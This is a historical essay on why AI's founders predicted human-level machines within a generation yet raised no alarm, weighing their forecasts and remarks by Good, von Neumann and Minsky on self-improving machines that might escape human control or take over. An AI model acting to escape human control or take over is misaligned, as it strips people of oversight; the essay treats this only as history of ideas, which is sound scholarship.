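# Why AI founders who predicted human-level machines within a generation raised no alarm

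## The founders, their early programs and the puzzle of their calm

Artificial intelligence became a named field of research in 1956. Over the next fifteen years or so, several of its founders said in print and in lectures that a human-level machine, one able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, would arrive within a few decades. They said far less about what might go wrong after that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, called this silence "a lacuna that astonishes". It needs explaining, because researchers who expect their work to produce a mind as good as their own have an obvious reason to ask who will be in charge afterwards.

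### The people

John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" and used it in an August 1955 proposal written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. The four asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to work at Dartmouth College for a summer. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that used language, formed concepts and improved themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one such problem in a single summer. In *AI Turns Fifty*, a history of the run-up to the meeting, Cordeschi (2007) counts Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Arthur Samuel among those who came. Afterwards Newell and Simon built up a centre of the field at Carnegie in Pittsburgh, Minsky built one up at MIT, and McCarthy did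 so at Stanford, while Samuel worked at IBM.

These five are the founders whose calm needs explaining. Their nearest British counterpart was Donald Michie at Edinburgh, who carried on the work of the mathematician Alan Turing and called the subject machine intelligence, the usual British term at the time.

Before he worked with computers, Simon studied how people in organisations reach decisions. Newell had a physics degree and had given up pure mathematics after a year at Princeton. He was observing Air Force crews at simulated radar screens at the RAND Corporation, a think tank in California. Simon (1997) recounts in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his partner, how Newell and a RAND programmer, Cliff Shaw, got a primitive calculator to print mock radar maps, and so learned that computers could handle symbols as well as numbers. In September 1954 Newell heard a talk about a program that learned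 to recognise letters. He called the talk his "conversion experience", and within months he had moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon. He stayed on RAND's payroll and enrolled for a doctorate in industrial management.

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) offered a psychological theory meant to predict how a person handles a given task. Cordeschi reports that Simon later separated the aim of building machines that do a job efficiently, by whatever means, from the aim of understanding the human mind by imitating it. Someone with the second aim judges a program by how closely it follows a person, and may have little reason to think about abilities beyond a person's. This is a guess about habits of mind, but it fits Newell and Simon.

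### Three programs

The first program to attract attention was the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon worked through it by hand in December 1955 and had it running on a RAND computer the following summer. Finding proofs is hard because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Bostrom illustrates this with a system of five axioms and one rule of inference. A computer can find a five-line proof in that system by trying all 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, but a fifty-line proof has 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for any computer to try. The Logic Theorist instead searched by heuristics, or rules of thumb, working backwards from the theorem towards the axioms and leaving most possibilities unchecked.

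History of Information's online article *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. To its makers' surprise, the program found a new proof of theorem 2.85 that was better than the one in the book.

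In the summer of 1957, Newell and Simon studied the record of one person thinking aloud while working on logic problems, and drew from it the procedure behind the General Problem Solver, which they named means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, looks up an action that usually reduces that kind of difference, takes it, and compares again. Someone who has to be in another city, for example, notices the distance, recalls that trains shorten distances, and then notices that he has no ticket. The procedure doesn't guarantee success, but it can be used on different kinds of problems, which is why the program was called general. People still did a good part of the thinking before the machine began, because they had to supply the description of the problem, the list of possible actions, and usually the information about which action reduced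 which difference.

Samuel's checkers program first ran in 1952, and by the mid-1950s he had a version that learned. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better than the person who had programmed it after eight or ten hours of machine play. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position.

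The public reputation of Samuel's checkers program was much better than its play. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a showing for shareholders in 1956 and predicted that the stock would rise fifteen points, which it did. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's newsletter described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the best players in the country. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints a less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who built a much stronger checkers program decades later. Nealey had not yet won a state title. The game was a draw until he blundered on his sixteenth move, and he later missed a blunder by the machine. Nealey won the return match, played by post, with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two contenders for the world championship each played four games against the program and won all eight. Samuel acknowledged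 in the abstract of his follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program still could not outplay masters.

People who thought that all intelligent behaviour rests on a few great principles, which one could isolate in chess as well as anywhere, could find grounds for expecting a human-level machine even in a logic prover, a puzzle solver and a middling checkers player. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a history of the field that attributes this belief to the first generation. On that view, success at a narrow task was evidence about intelligence as a whole. The Logic Theorist had also outdone its makers by finding a new proof, and the checkers player had beaten Samuel. So the idea of a machine surpassing its author was familiar by 1959. A superhuman machine, meaning one that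 exceeds people across the whole range of intellectual work, would be a much larger step.

### Bostrom's complaint

Bostrom writes that the pioneers believed human-level machines were close, yet "mostly did not contemplate the possibility of greater-than-human AI". He also charges that they mostly did not acknowledge that their work might carry any risk, and gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to safety or to the ethics of making artificial minds. He adds that this is surprising even by the low standards of technology assessment at the time, anticipating the reply that nobody in the 1950s thought about such things.

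Bostrom offers an explanation for the first charge. He pictures the pioneers' "speculation muscle" as too tired from imagining human-level machines to manage the next step. This may be right, but it is one of several possible explanations and needs its own evidence. The second charge is stronger than the puzzle requires. If a founder wrote even one sentence about danger, then "no lip service" is false of him, and one can still wonder why he wrote only one. Bostrom partly concedes this with his "for the most part" and with an endnote of exceptions, which cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a warning in 1960, and Minsky only for something he wrote in 1984.

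It is now common to complain that early researchers largely neglected long-term safety. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the technical literature, repeats the complaint and says the reason was that they thought the risks were distant. That explanation fits poorly with Simon's twenty-year forecast, which is quoted on the same page.

### The puzzle as an argument

Written out, the reasoning behind the complaint has four premises about any given founder.

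1. He sincerely expected human-level machines within about a generation.
2. He saw that they would go on to exceed people.
3. He did not think the danger already dealt with.
4. He was free and willing to say so at the time.

Anyone for whom all four premises are true should have raised an alarm. So if a founder raised none, either one of the premises is false for him or he was negligent. The argument applies to one man at one date. What was true of Simon in 1960 may not have been true of Minsky in 1970, so one explanation may not cover every founder.

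Some readers reject the first premise, holding that the forecasts were high spirits or shorthand for something more modest, and that nobody should take them literally. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon was reason enough to start thinking about it, because the repercussions would be so enormous, and Bostrom reasons the same way. If they are right, excusing a founder's silence requires showing that he privately thought such a machine very unlikely in his time, not just that he exaggerated.

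Bostrom's tired muscle is a denial of the second premise: the founders pictured a machine as clever as a person and stopped there.

Two beliefs would make the third premise false. A founder might have held that a machine whose goals people have programmed will stay under their control (the controllability assumption), or he might have expected, without much argument, that intelligent machines would on balance do good (the benevolence assumption). Either belief would be enough to keep him calm. But the first assumption could be true and the second false, since a machine can obey its programmers perfectly and still do harm on their behalf.

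The remaining premise is that the founders were free and willing to speak. On one account, they had a young field to fund and defend, and talk of danger would have hurt it. On another, they thought it was too early to act. The second account fits the premise a little awkwardly, because someone who thinks precautions are premature can still say in public that there is a danger ahead, without asking anyone to do anything about it.

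### Mentions and alarms

In this report, an "alarm" is a public warning that the machines may do grave harm, together with a call to do something about it now, and a "mention" is any remark about such harm that falls short of that.

*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas that Muehlhauser compiled under his screen name, lukeprog (2012), has clear cases of both mentions and alarms. In 1951 Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". This is a mention, because in the lines quoted he doesn't ask anyone to do anything. Good wrote in 1959 that self-improving machines might bring Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. This is closer to an alarm, since he says what the machines' makers ought to do, but he doesn't call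 on them to begin. In 1970 he did raise an alarm, when he called for people to have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly by 1980 and proposed founding an association for the purpose.

Lists of forerunners tend to blur the difference. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, groups Turing, Wiener and Good together as people who warned. By that standard some of the founders may also count as having warned, and the puzzle would disappear only because the word was used loosely.

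### What could tell the explanations apart

The founders' publications can't show why they raised no alarm, because any of the possible causes would leave the same silence in print. Private letters would be the best evidence. A founder who kept quiet to protect his grants should have been more open with a friend, while one who never thought of the danger wouldn't have mentioned it in letters either. Letters are less useful for showing whether the founders assumed they could control such machines, because people seldom write down what they take for granted.

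Context can also affect what a quotation means. Muehlhauser checked the sources of the best-known forecasts and found that one reads differently with its next few lines restored, and that the supposed speaker of another denied having said it. In *Large Language Model Safety*, the machines in Simon's famous forecast can do "everything that a man can do", but Simon wrote "any work that a man can do", in a passage about jobs. Later recollections need more caution. Minsky described his outlook of about 1970 in an interview published in 1997, and Muehlhauser points out that nobody can be sure he remembered it correctly.

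Good expected human-level machines at least as soon as the founders did; in 1962 he guessed they would arrive in 1978. He had no information that the founders lacked, yet he recognized the danger his forecast implied, so it was possible at the time to make that inference. Good had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, was a statistician, and had no artificial intelligence laboratory to keep funded. Any of these might explain why he differed from the founders, but one man's case cannot show which did.

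## Did the founders mean their forecasts literally?

If the founders didn't expect a human-level machine in their own time, that alone would explain why they raised no alarm. They may have exaggerated to please an audience, or meant something narrower than their words suggest. The best evidence is what each man said and whether he stood by it when challenged or as the deadline approached.

There is less of this evidence than one would expect from a few famous quotations. Muehlhauser concluded from his reading that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now commonly exaggerate what the best-known forecasts implied. In the second half of his study, hosted by Coefficient Giving, he adds that the vast majority of early papers give no date for anything like a human-level machine. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to say so in print.

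### The banquet speech of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. His listeners used mathematics to solve management problems, such as scheduling production. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* and explained that Simon had delivered it but the content was joint. So the predictions are Newell's too, although people usually credit Simon alone.

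The blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts, which show how Simon led up to the predictions. He told the audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, meaning problems that someone can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's important decisions were of another kind. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is searching for words and has no formula to apply. Simon said that heuristic programs were beginning to bring such problems within a computer's reach. He then predicted that within ten years:

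1. a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

None of these is a forecast of a human-level machine, since a machine could be chess champion and unable to do anything else. A few lines later, Simon made the general claim that "in a visible future" machines would handle problems over a range "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but he gave no date. Muehlhauser finds Simon's meaning unclear, though next to four ten-year predictions the remark sounds to him like it refers to the next few decades. Anyone who quotes the speech as a ten-year forecast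 of human-level machines has confused the general claim with the dated predictions.

Simon's hedges suggest that he meant his forecasts seriously and wasn't just playing to the occasion. He called his own assertions very strong, warned that successful programs were still very few, and based his dates on the speed of recent research. He and Newell also had an early chance to retreat, when the mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the speech in print. Simon and Newell (1958) responded in a *Letter to the Editor*, addressing in turn the charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Bellman had objected to their saying, without further explanation, that machines think, learn and create. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote their answer about these words: "we meant by them exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of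 humans". That reply doesn't address the dates, but it shows that they meant "machines that think" literally.

### Twenty years to do any work

Simon put a date on the broad claim in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks this prediction is weaker than it looks, because Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage. These included driving earth-moving equipment, serving customers face to face and solving some kinds of problems that have no set procedure.

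The context seems to weaken the sentence less than Muehlhauser suggests. Simon began the claim about ability with "technologically" and the claim about jobs with "economically". A person can keep a job that a machine could also do, if the machine is worth more somewhere else, so the list of surviving jobs is compatible with machines that can do all of them. The context does leave open whether Simon was thinking of one machine or many. His sentence would also be true if there were a different special-purpose machine for every occupation, and none of them would need general intelligence. Even so, a set of machines that could together do all human work is close enough to a human-level machine for the first premise.

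### Minsky's dates

In 1961 Minsky said he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was thirty-three, so a lifetime allowed him several decades, and he hedged with "may". But he also said "surpass", which goes further than anything in Simon's two statements.

The same year, Minsky and McCarthy argued the point in public with John Pierce, a sceptic and research director at Bell Labs. Pierce had given a lecture on what computers could not yet do, and McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false because it took no account of change. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. He also thought it possible, though he doubted it, that a 704 with a larger memory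 could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from the 2010s is about 2.9 million times as fast as a 704. Minsky distinguished between what he would bet on and what he merely would not rule out, which suggests that he was reporting what he believed.

Pierce was not persuaded. He asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it, and he called talk of a future that nobody can disprove "good clean fun". So at least one listener at the time treated the forecasts as a kind of game. But he was teasing opponents who had just offered him a bet, and his remark is better evidence of his own view than of theirs.

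In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business readers of *Fortune*, Burck (1964) reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. The wording is Burck's, and "in many ways" covers less than the whole range of intellectual work. Minsky also made the prediction conditional on very smart people working very long hours. He said that a machine that could hold a reasonable conversation might take ten years, or five with hard work, and that "if we loaf, we may never have it".

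Three years later, in 1967, Minsky published a forecast under his own name. He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. "Substantially" leaves him some room, but the forecast covers nearly everything the mind does, and the words are his own, not a reporter's. His dates are also consistent. Thirty years from 1964 and a generation from 1967 both end in the 1990s, when he would be in his sixties and still within the lifetime he had spoken of in 1961. This consistency is some evidence that he was not only trying to impress.

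### The disputed timetable in *Life*

In November 1970 *Life* magazine printed a much bolder forecast. In an article about a Stanford robot called Shakey, the reporter Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and often said they would need fifteen years.

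Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that many direct quotations in the article were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team was changing computers throughout his visit and never showed him anything. Muehlhauser gathered these accounts from two histories of the field and a later interview.

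Other errors in Darrach's article can be confirmed without a witness. He misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from earth, but one historian of the field wrote that it could barely negotiate straight corridors. Resting any claim about Minsky on this article alone would be unwise. The fifteen-year forecast that Darrach attributed to the others comes from the same reporting and deserves the same doubt, although it wasn't outlandish, since about a quarter of the specialists in a 1972 poll expected human-level machines within twenty years.

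The denial doesn't settle what Minsky believed in 1970, because he could truthfully deny having said "three to eight years" and still have expected human-level machines in twenty-five. In the 1997 interview he described his 1970 outlook as realism and summed it up with McCarthy's remark that hard work would produce an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. But the earliest case Muehlhauser could find of Minsky using that line is from 1981, after a decade in which researchers had learned to be careful. The remark also fits badly with the conviction Minsky had expressed in print in 1967. The rebuttal he wrote at the time of the *Life* article might show what he expected, but Muehlhauser lists as an open question whether anyone still has a copy. Even without the *Life* timetable, the most extreme forecast of the period, Minsky's own statements of 1961 and 1967 remain as evidence.

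### McCarthy's wide range

McCarthy seems more likely to have meant his forecasts loosely. In a 1977 article he said that progress would need conceptual breakthroughs: "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years", and in 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots. If he already thought this in 1960, he could hardly have been counting on a human-level machine within a generation.

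Muehlhauser found no trace of the line before 1977, and the limited evidence about McCarthy's earlier views mostly suggests that he was optimistic. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy set up his Stanford project in 1963 with the "then-plausible" aim of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. McCarthy recalled in 2006 that the Dartmouth summer had disappointed him mainly because the problem was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Both recollections date from decades after the events, but there is also evidence from the time. In his 1961 argument with Pierce, McCarthy took the optimist's side, though he gave no date. Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy began with expectations much like Simon's and Minsky's and widened them later.

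People also gave wide ranges in earlier forecasts. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a period in which people and computers would think as partners, before machines could do much by themselves. He put its length at fifteen years but said it might be ten or 500. So if McCarthy already held such a view in the early 1960s, it would not have been unusual for him to say so.

McCarthy's range of five to 500 years could imply very different chances of success within thirty years, depending on how he spread the probability across it. If he thought every year in the range equally likely, the chance was 25/495, or about 5 per cent. If he thought equal ratios of time equally likely, so that success was as likely between five and fifty years as between fifty and 500, the chance was log 6 / log 100, or about 39 per cent. McCarthy never said which he meant, and may not have meant anything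 so exact. If Good was right that even a small chance was reason enough to start thinking about the consequences, then 5 per cent was already too high to excuse McCarthy from doing so.

### What Simon said afterwards

By October 1964, Simon's ten-year predictions had only three years left to come true. Burck reported that Simon still thought them justified and was sticking to them, though he wrote in the same article that no program could yet play chess much better than an advanced novice. If Simon had made the predictions only for effect at a banquet, he could easily have laughed them off or moved the dates at this point.

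Simon defended the list for the rest of his life. In 1991 he said that he still felt good about the chess prediction and that only the time frame had been a bit short. In 1994 he told Stewart, in *OMNI INTERVIEW*, that everything except chess had come true within the ten years, perhaps with some quibbling over one word. His "alibi" for chess, as he called it, was that he had thought the field so exciting that far more people would work on computer chess than did. Samuel had told Burck in 1964 that nobody had yet given chess enough time or thought, so Simon's explanation was more than hindsight. His excuse also suggests that he had meant the prediction literally.

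In 1998 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*).

The best support for a looser reading comes from a memoir by Hans Berliner, a chess master who became Simon's student and then his colleague, reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Berliner laughed at the prediction when he first heard it, because he had seen articles on the chess program behind it and knew how weakly it played. Whenever the two men discussed it in later years, Simon said that science needed such predictions because they galvanised a field towards important goals. He would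 also mention Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight, which nobody reads as a promise to achieve it by a certain date.

Berliner was recalling conversations from long before, and he puts the speech in the wrong year. But if he reports Simon's view correctly, the alibi suggests that Simon believed his forecast and also announced it to rouse others. If the ten-year estimate held only if many people joined in, a bold public forecast was one way to get them to join. The sociologist Turkle (1991) came to a similar judgement in *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas*, her review of Simon's autobiography. She did not think he meant his large claims as hyperbole, but she thought he simplified the path ahead to start and protect a new discipline, and left the caveats to other people.

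Patrick Winston, who led MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory after Minsky, told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He didn't say whose forecasts he had in mind, and people who exaggerate a date may still believe in a slightly later one.

Simon's private remarks, so far as they survive, sound like his public ones. In October 1956 he wrote to Bertrand Russell that the Logic Theorist's solutions had involved genuine discovery. The writer Pamela McCorduck, a friend who talked with him almost weekly in the 1970s, describes their conversations in the chapter *Herbert Simon* of *This Could Be Important*. Her journal for November 1974 records him proposing a vote on whether computers that shared human values should be allowed to replace people. He liked to provoke his dinner companions, and the entry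 gives no timetable, so it is weak evidence about dates. Still, he gave her no sign that the subject was only for show. McCorduck found his explanation of the 1957 predictions not entirely convincing and wondered what had driven him to such far-fetched claims. She doubted his judgement but doesn't accuse him of saying things he did not believe.

### How the 1957 predictions turned out

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline Simon had set in his speech. In 1994 Simon had told Stewart that it would take forty years from the speech, and this revised estimate was right.

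The computer did not win the way Simon had expected. He wanted programs to use the rules of thumb that strong players use, but Deep Blue could calculate 200 million positions a second. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote one of its programmers as saying that it was in no way an artificial intelligence project. According to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon*, Simon was pleased that his prediction had come true but disappointed that it had taken brute force. He conceded less in print. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata argued that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since its match with Kasparov the year before. That was worth less than one extra move by one side, so most of the improvement must have come from better knowledge of chess. Some founders had taken winning at chess as a key to general intelligence, but on either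 account Deep Blue won without it and could do very little apart from play chess.

The theorem prediction has now plainly come true, 59 years after Simon's deadline. In November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

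Simon, though, had counted the theorem prediction as fulfilled by 1967, which he could do only by changing it. He had predicted in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, but in the version he gave Stewart, a computer only had to prove a "significant" one.

He did something similar with music. In 1994 he said that he had played computer-composed pieces from the University of Illinois to several professional musicians, without telling them what they were hearing, and that they had found the pieces aesthetically interesting. But the original prediction required critics to find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music. By the standard Simon used in 1994, the prediction had come true before he made it, since he told his audience in 1957 that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting.

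The prediction about psychology did not come true by its deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where Simon's approach should have been welcome, and found that its researchers were still not running any simulations of thinking in 1969. They had a computer, but in 1965–66 they spent 56 of the 83 hours they used it each week on debugging and maintenance. Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only after they had personal computers, from the late 1970s. Even that was less than the prediction claimed, which was that most theories would take the form of programs or statements about them.

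Simon marked his predictions generously, adjusting the wording to claim success. This suggests that he cared about having been right, so he probably meant them seriously. But he may also have had a low bar in mind. Turkle observes that Simon equated modelling elements of human logic in a machine with creating intelligence. If so, he could have expected machines to cover the whole range of human problems but perform only modestly at each. Such machines would be much less frightening than ones as good as a person at everything. This is the most plausible weaker reading of the "visible future" remark, and it doesn't require Simon to have been insincere. It doesn't work for the 1960 sentence, because a machine that can do any work that a man can do has to do it well enough to hold the job.

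### Where the explanation works

Samuel's lack of alarm needs little explanation. He made a bold forecast to Burck in 1964, that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss tasks with computers almost as they did with employees. But he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Claude Shannon, who signed the Dartmouth proposal but is not one of the five, was even more sceptical. In 1963 he asked what to do if machines became smarter than people and started to take over. He answered that, judging by the machines of the day, that bridge was a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all". He had considered the danger and set it aside because he did not expect such machines. If the other founders had privately agreed with him, their lack of alarm would not be puzzling.

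McCarthy may have come to agree with him by 1977, but there is no evidence that he did in the 1960s. Even the widest range he forecast leaves a real chance of early success.

The explanation that the founders didn't mean their forecasts literally fails for Simon and Newell, who insisted in 1958 that they meant their words in the ordinary sense. Simon put a date on the broad claim in 1960 and was still defending the original list of predictions in 1964. The explanation also fails for Minsky, at least from 1961 to 1967. What he expected in 1970 is less certain, but by then he had been predicting machines as intelligent as people for nearly a decade in sources other than *Life*.

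## Did the founders see past human-level machines, and what did they say?

A founder could have meant his forecast literally and still have pictured nothing beyond human-level machines. He would then have expected a new kind of colleague, or a new competitor for jobs, but nothing able to outwit everyone. Bostrom believes this was true of most of the pioneers. At least three of them publicly discussed machines that would surpass humans, but only briefly.

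### Why human level need not be the end

Suppose a machine reasons exactly as well as a capable person. It would also have the ordinary advantages of a computer. It wouldn't forget what it had read, and if it thought a thousand times as fast as the person, it would get through a year of thought in under nine hours. So a machine that only equaled people in general ability would beat them at most things that take time.

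Samuel knew about these advantages from checkers. He told Burck that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a man years. He concluded that the computer was not categorically superior to man. That seems fair for a machine without imagination, but it would not be fair for one with the same speed and memory and as much imagination as Samuel.

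A machine might also improve its own design. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a human-level machine could do it about as well as its designers, and a slightly better machine could do it slightly better. Good based his "explosion" on this step, but the mathematician John von Neumann had come close to it ten years earlier. In passages from 1948 and 1949 that lukeprog quotes, von Neumann considered automata that build other automata. Below a critical level of complexity, automata can build only simpler ones, so complexity declines with each generation. Above that level, they can build more complex ones, and the growth can become explosive.

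Let *a* be a program's ability at designing programs, and *f(a)* the ability of the best program it can design. While *f(a)* is less than *a*, the program cannot design one better than itself. Once *f(a)* is greater than *a*, each round of self-improvement adds ability, but the gains may shrink. If the first round adds 10 per cent, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. A machine that crossed the threshold at human level would surpass people, and how far would depend on how quickly the gains shrank.

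### How Simon and Newell ended their speech

In the version he published with Newell, Simon ended his 1957 banquet speech, famous for its four predictions, by discussing the place of human beings. He said that engines had already forced people to rethink their role in a world where machines had more physical power and speed, and that heuristic programs would force them to do so again when machines surpassed them in intellectual power and speed. He took some comfort in the thought that the same research would teach people how their own minds work.

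In the same speech, Simon had said that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, so the remark was about more than fast calculation. A machine with that range and more intellectual power than a person is superhuman. Simon and Newell therefore foresaw machines beyond human level in 1957, before the field was two years old.

The founders did not present machines that surpass humans as a danger. Simon said people would have to reconsider their role, which is an upheaval but not obviously a harm, and he asked nobody to do anything about the machines. The passage barely counts as a mention of harm, and it is certainly not a worry, meaning a mention by someone who plainly fears that the harm will come.

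By 1964 they were, if anything, more cheerful. Burck reported that Simon looked forward confidently to computers "tossing off countless problems too ill structured for men to solve". These were the executive's problems from the 1957 speech, and he now expected machines to solve the ones people could not.

Burck also quoted Newell and Simon on how a machine might become creative. They imagined a very large program, written by different programmers over a long period, that could observe rich surroundings, choose its next step based on what it found, and modify itself from experience. They thought its behaviour would eventually become rich enough to produce "effective surprise", and they offered this as a reason to call the machine creative. By their definition, a creation has to surprise its creator too. A program that rewrites itself and surprises people might also be hard for its makers to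 control, but Newell and Simon didn't raise that point in the lines Burck printed.

The expectation that machines would surpass people was common enough that others planned their arguments around it. Licklider wanted support for partnerships between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, explaining that he wanted to avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for artificial intelligence. He presumably expected them to insist on it. He then turned to the interim, citing an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980.

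### Minsky on self-improving programs

Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence, and Burck quoted him as believing that an era was approaching that intelligent problem-solving machines would "quite possibly" dominate. His fullest statement appeared in his September 1966 essay for *Scientific American*, "Artificial Intelligence." The magazine reprinted part of it fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

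Minsky held that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not meet both conditions. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. The programs of 1966 were not quite clever enough, because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is the situation von Neumann had described below his critical level. Minsky wrote that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once programs got past that level.

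He then spent half a sentence on whether "we could retain some sort of control of the machines", adding "assuming that we would want to". His main point was that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people do and hope for.

The magazine's editors called this a veiled warning, but any warning is fairly well hidden. Minsky treated a takeover, meaning the loss of human control over important decisions, as an open possibility, which Simon had not done in 1957. The passage therefore mentions the possibility, but it is harder to say that it expresses worry. Minsky did not say that losing control would be bad, and his aside about whether people would want control suggests that it might not be. He did not raise an alarm, since he proposed no safeguard and asked for no delay.

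Still, he published the passage under his own name in a magazine for general readers, and it covers the whole sequence, from self-improvement to machines cleverer than people to doubt about who would be in charge. It is evidence against the explanation that he was calm because the possibility had never occurred to him.

### Samuel's objection

Samuel described much the same sequence to Burck but maintained that people would "necessarily be on top". He expected programs that would enable machines to modify their own rules, to modify the way they modified them, and to design and build more powerful machines. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how, so each advance in machines would first require people to gain a still greater understanding.

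This is an argument against the second premise, that machines would go on to exceed people, and Samuel's own program is a problem for it. Samuel knew how to make a machine learn checkers, which the program did not, but he can't have understood checkers better than the program did, since it beat him. Knowing how to build a learner is different from knowing what it will learn, and can require much less knowledge. If so, people could understand learning very well and still build a machine that surpassed them at everything it learned.

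Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. So he had considered a machine beyond human control but, like Shannon, dismissed it as something that would not happen.

### The remark about pets

The best-known sentence on the subject from these years is "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets", which Darrach (1970) attributed to Minsky in the *Life* article *Shaky, the first electronic person*. Darrach also reported that Minsky believed the problem of control would have to be solved before computers ran anything essential to society's survival, and that he said he had warned the Pentagon "again and again". If Minsky said all this, he raised an alarm. But Minsky and Raphael rejected the article's quotations, and it would be odd to dismiss the timetable it reported while accepting these remarks.

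The wording of the remark has also changed in retelling. American Heritage (2001) credited Minsky with saying that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets", and placed it beside his 1967 forecast. Minsky had already raised the question of control in his 1966 essay, which is some reason to think that Darrach did not invent the topic. But the essay is not evidence for the wording of the remark or for the warnings to the Pentagon.

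### What the public was afraid of

The founders were writing for people who had already thought about dangerous machines. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, and that the spread of automation set off a wide debate. Burck identified three resulting fears. People feared that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to put people in a humiliating and inferior position, and that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

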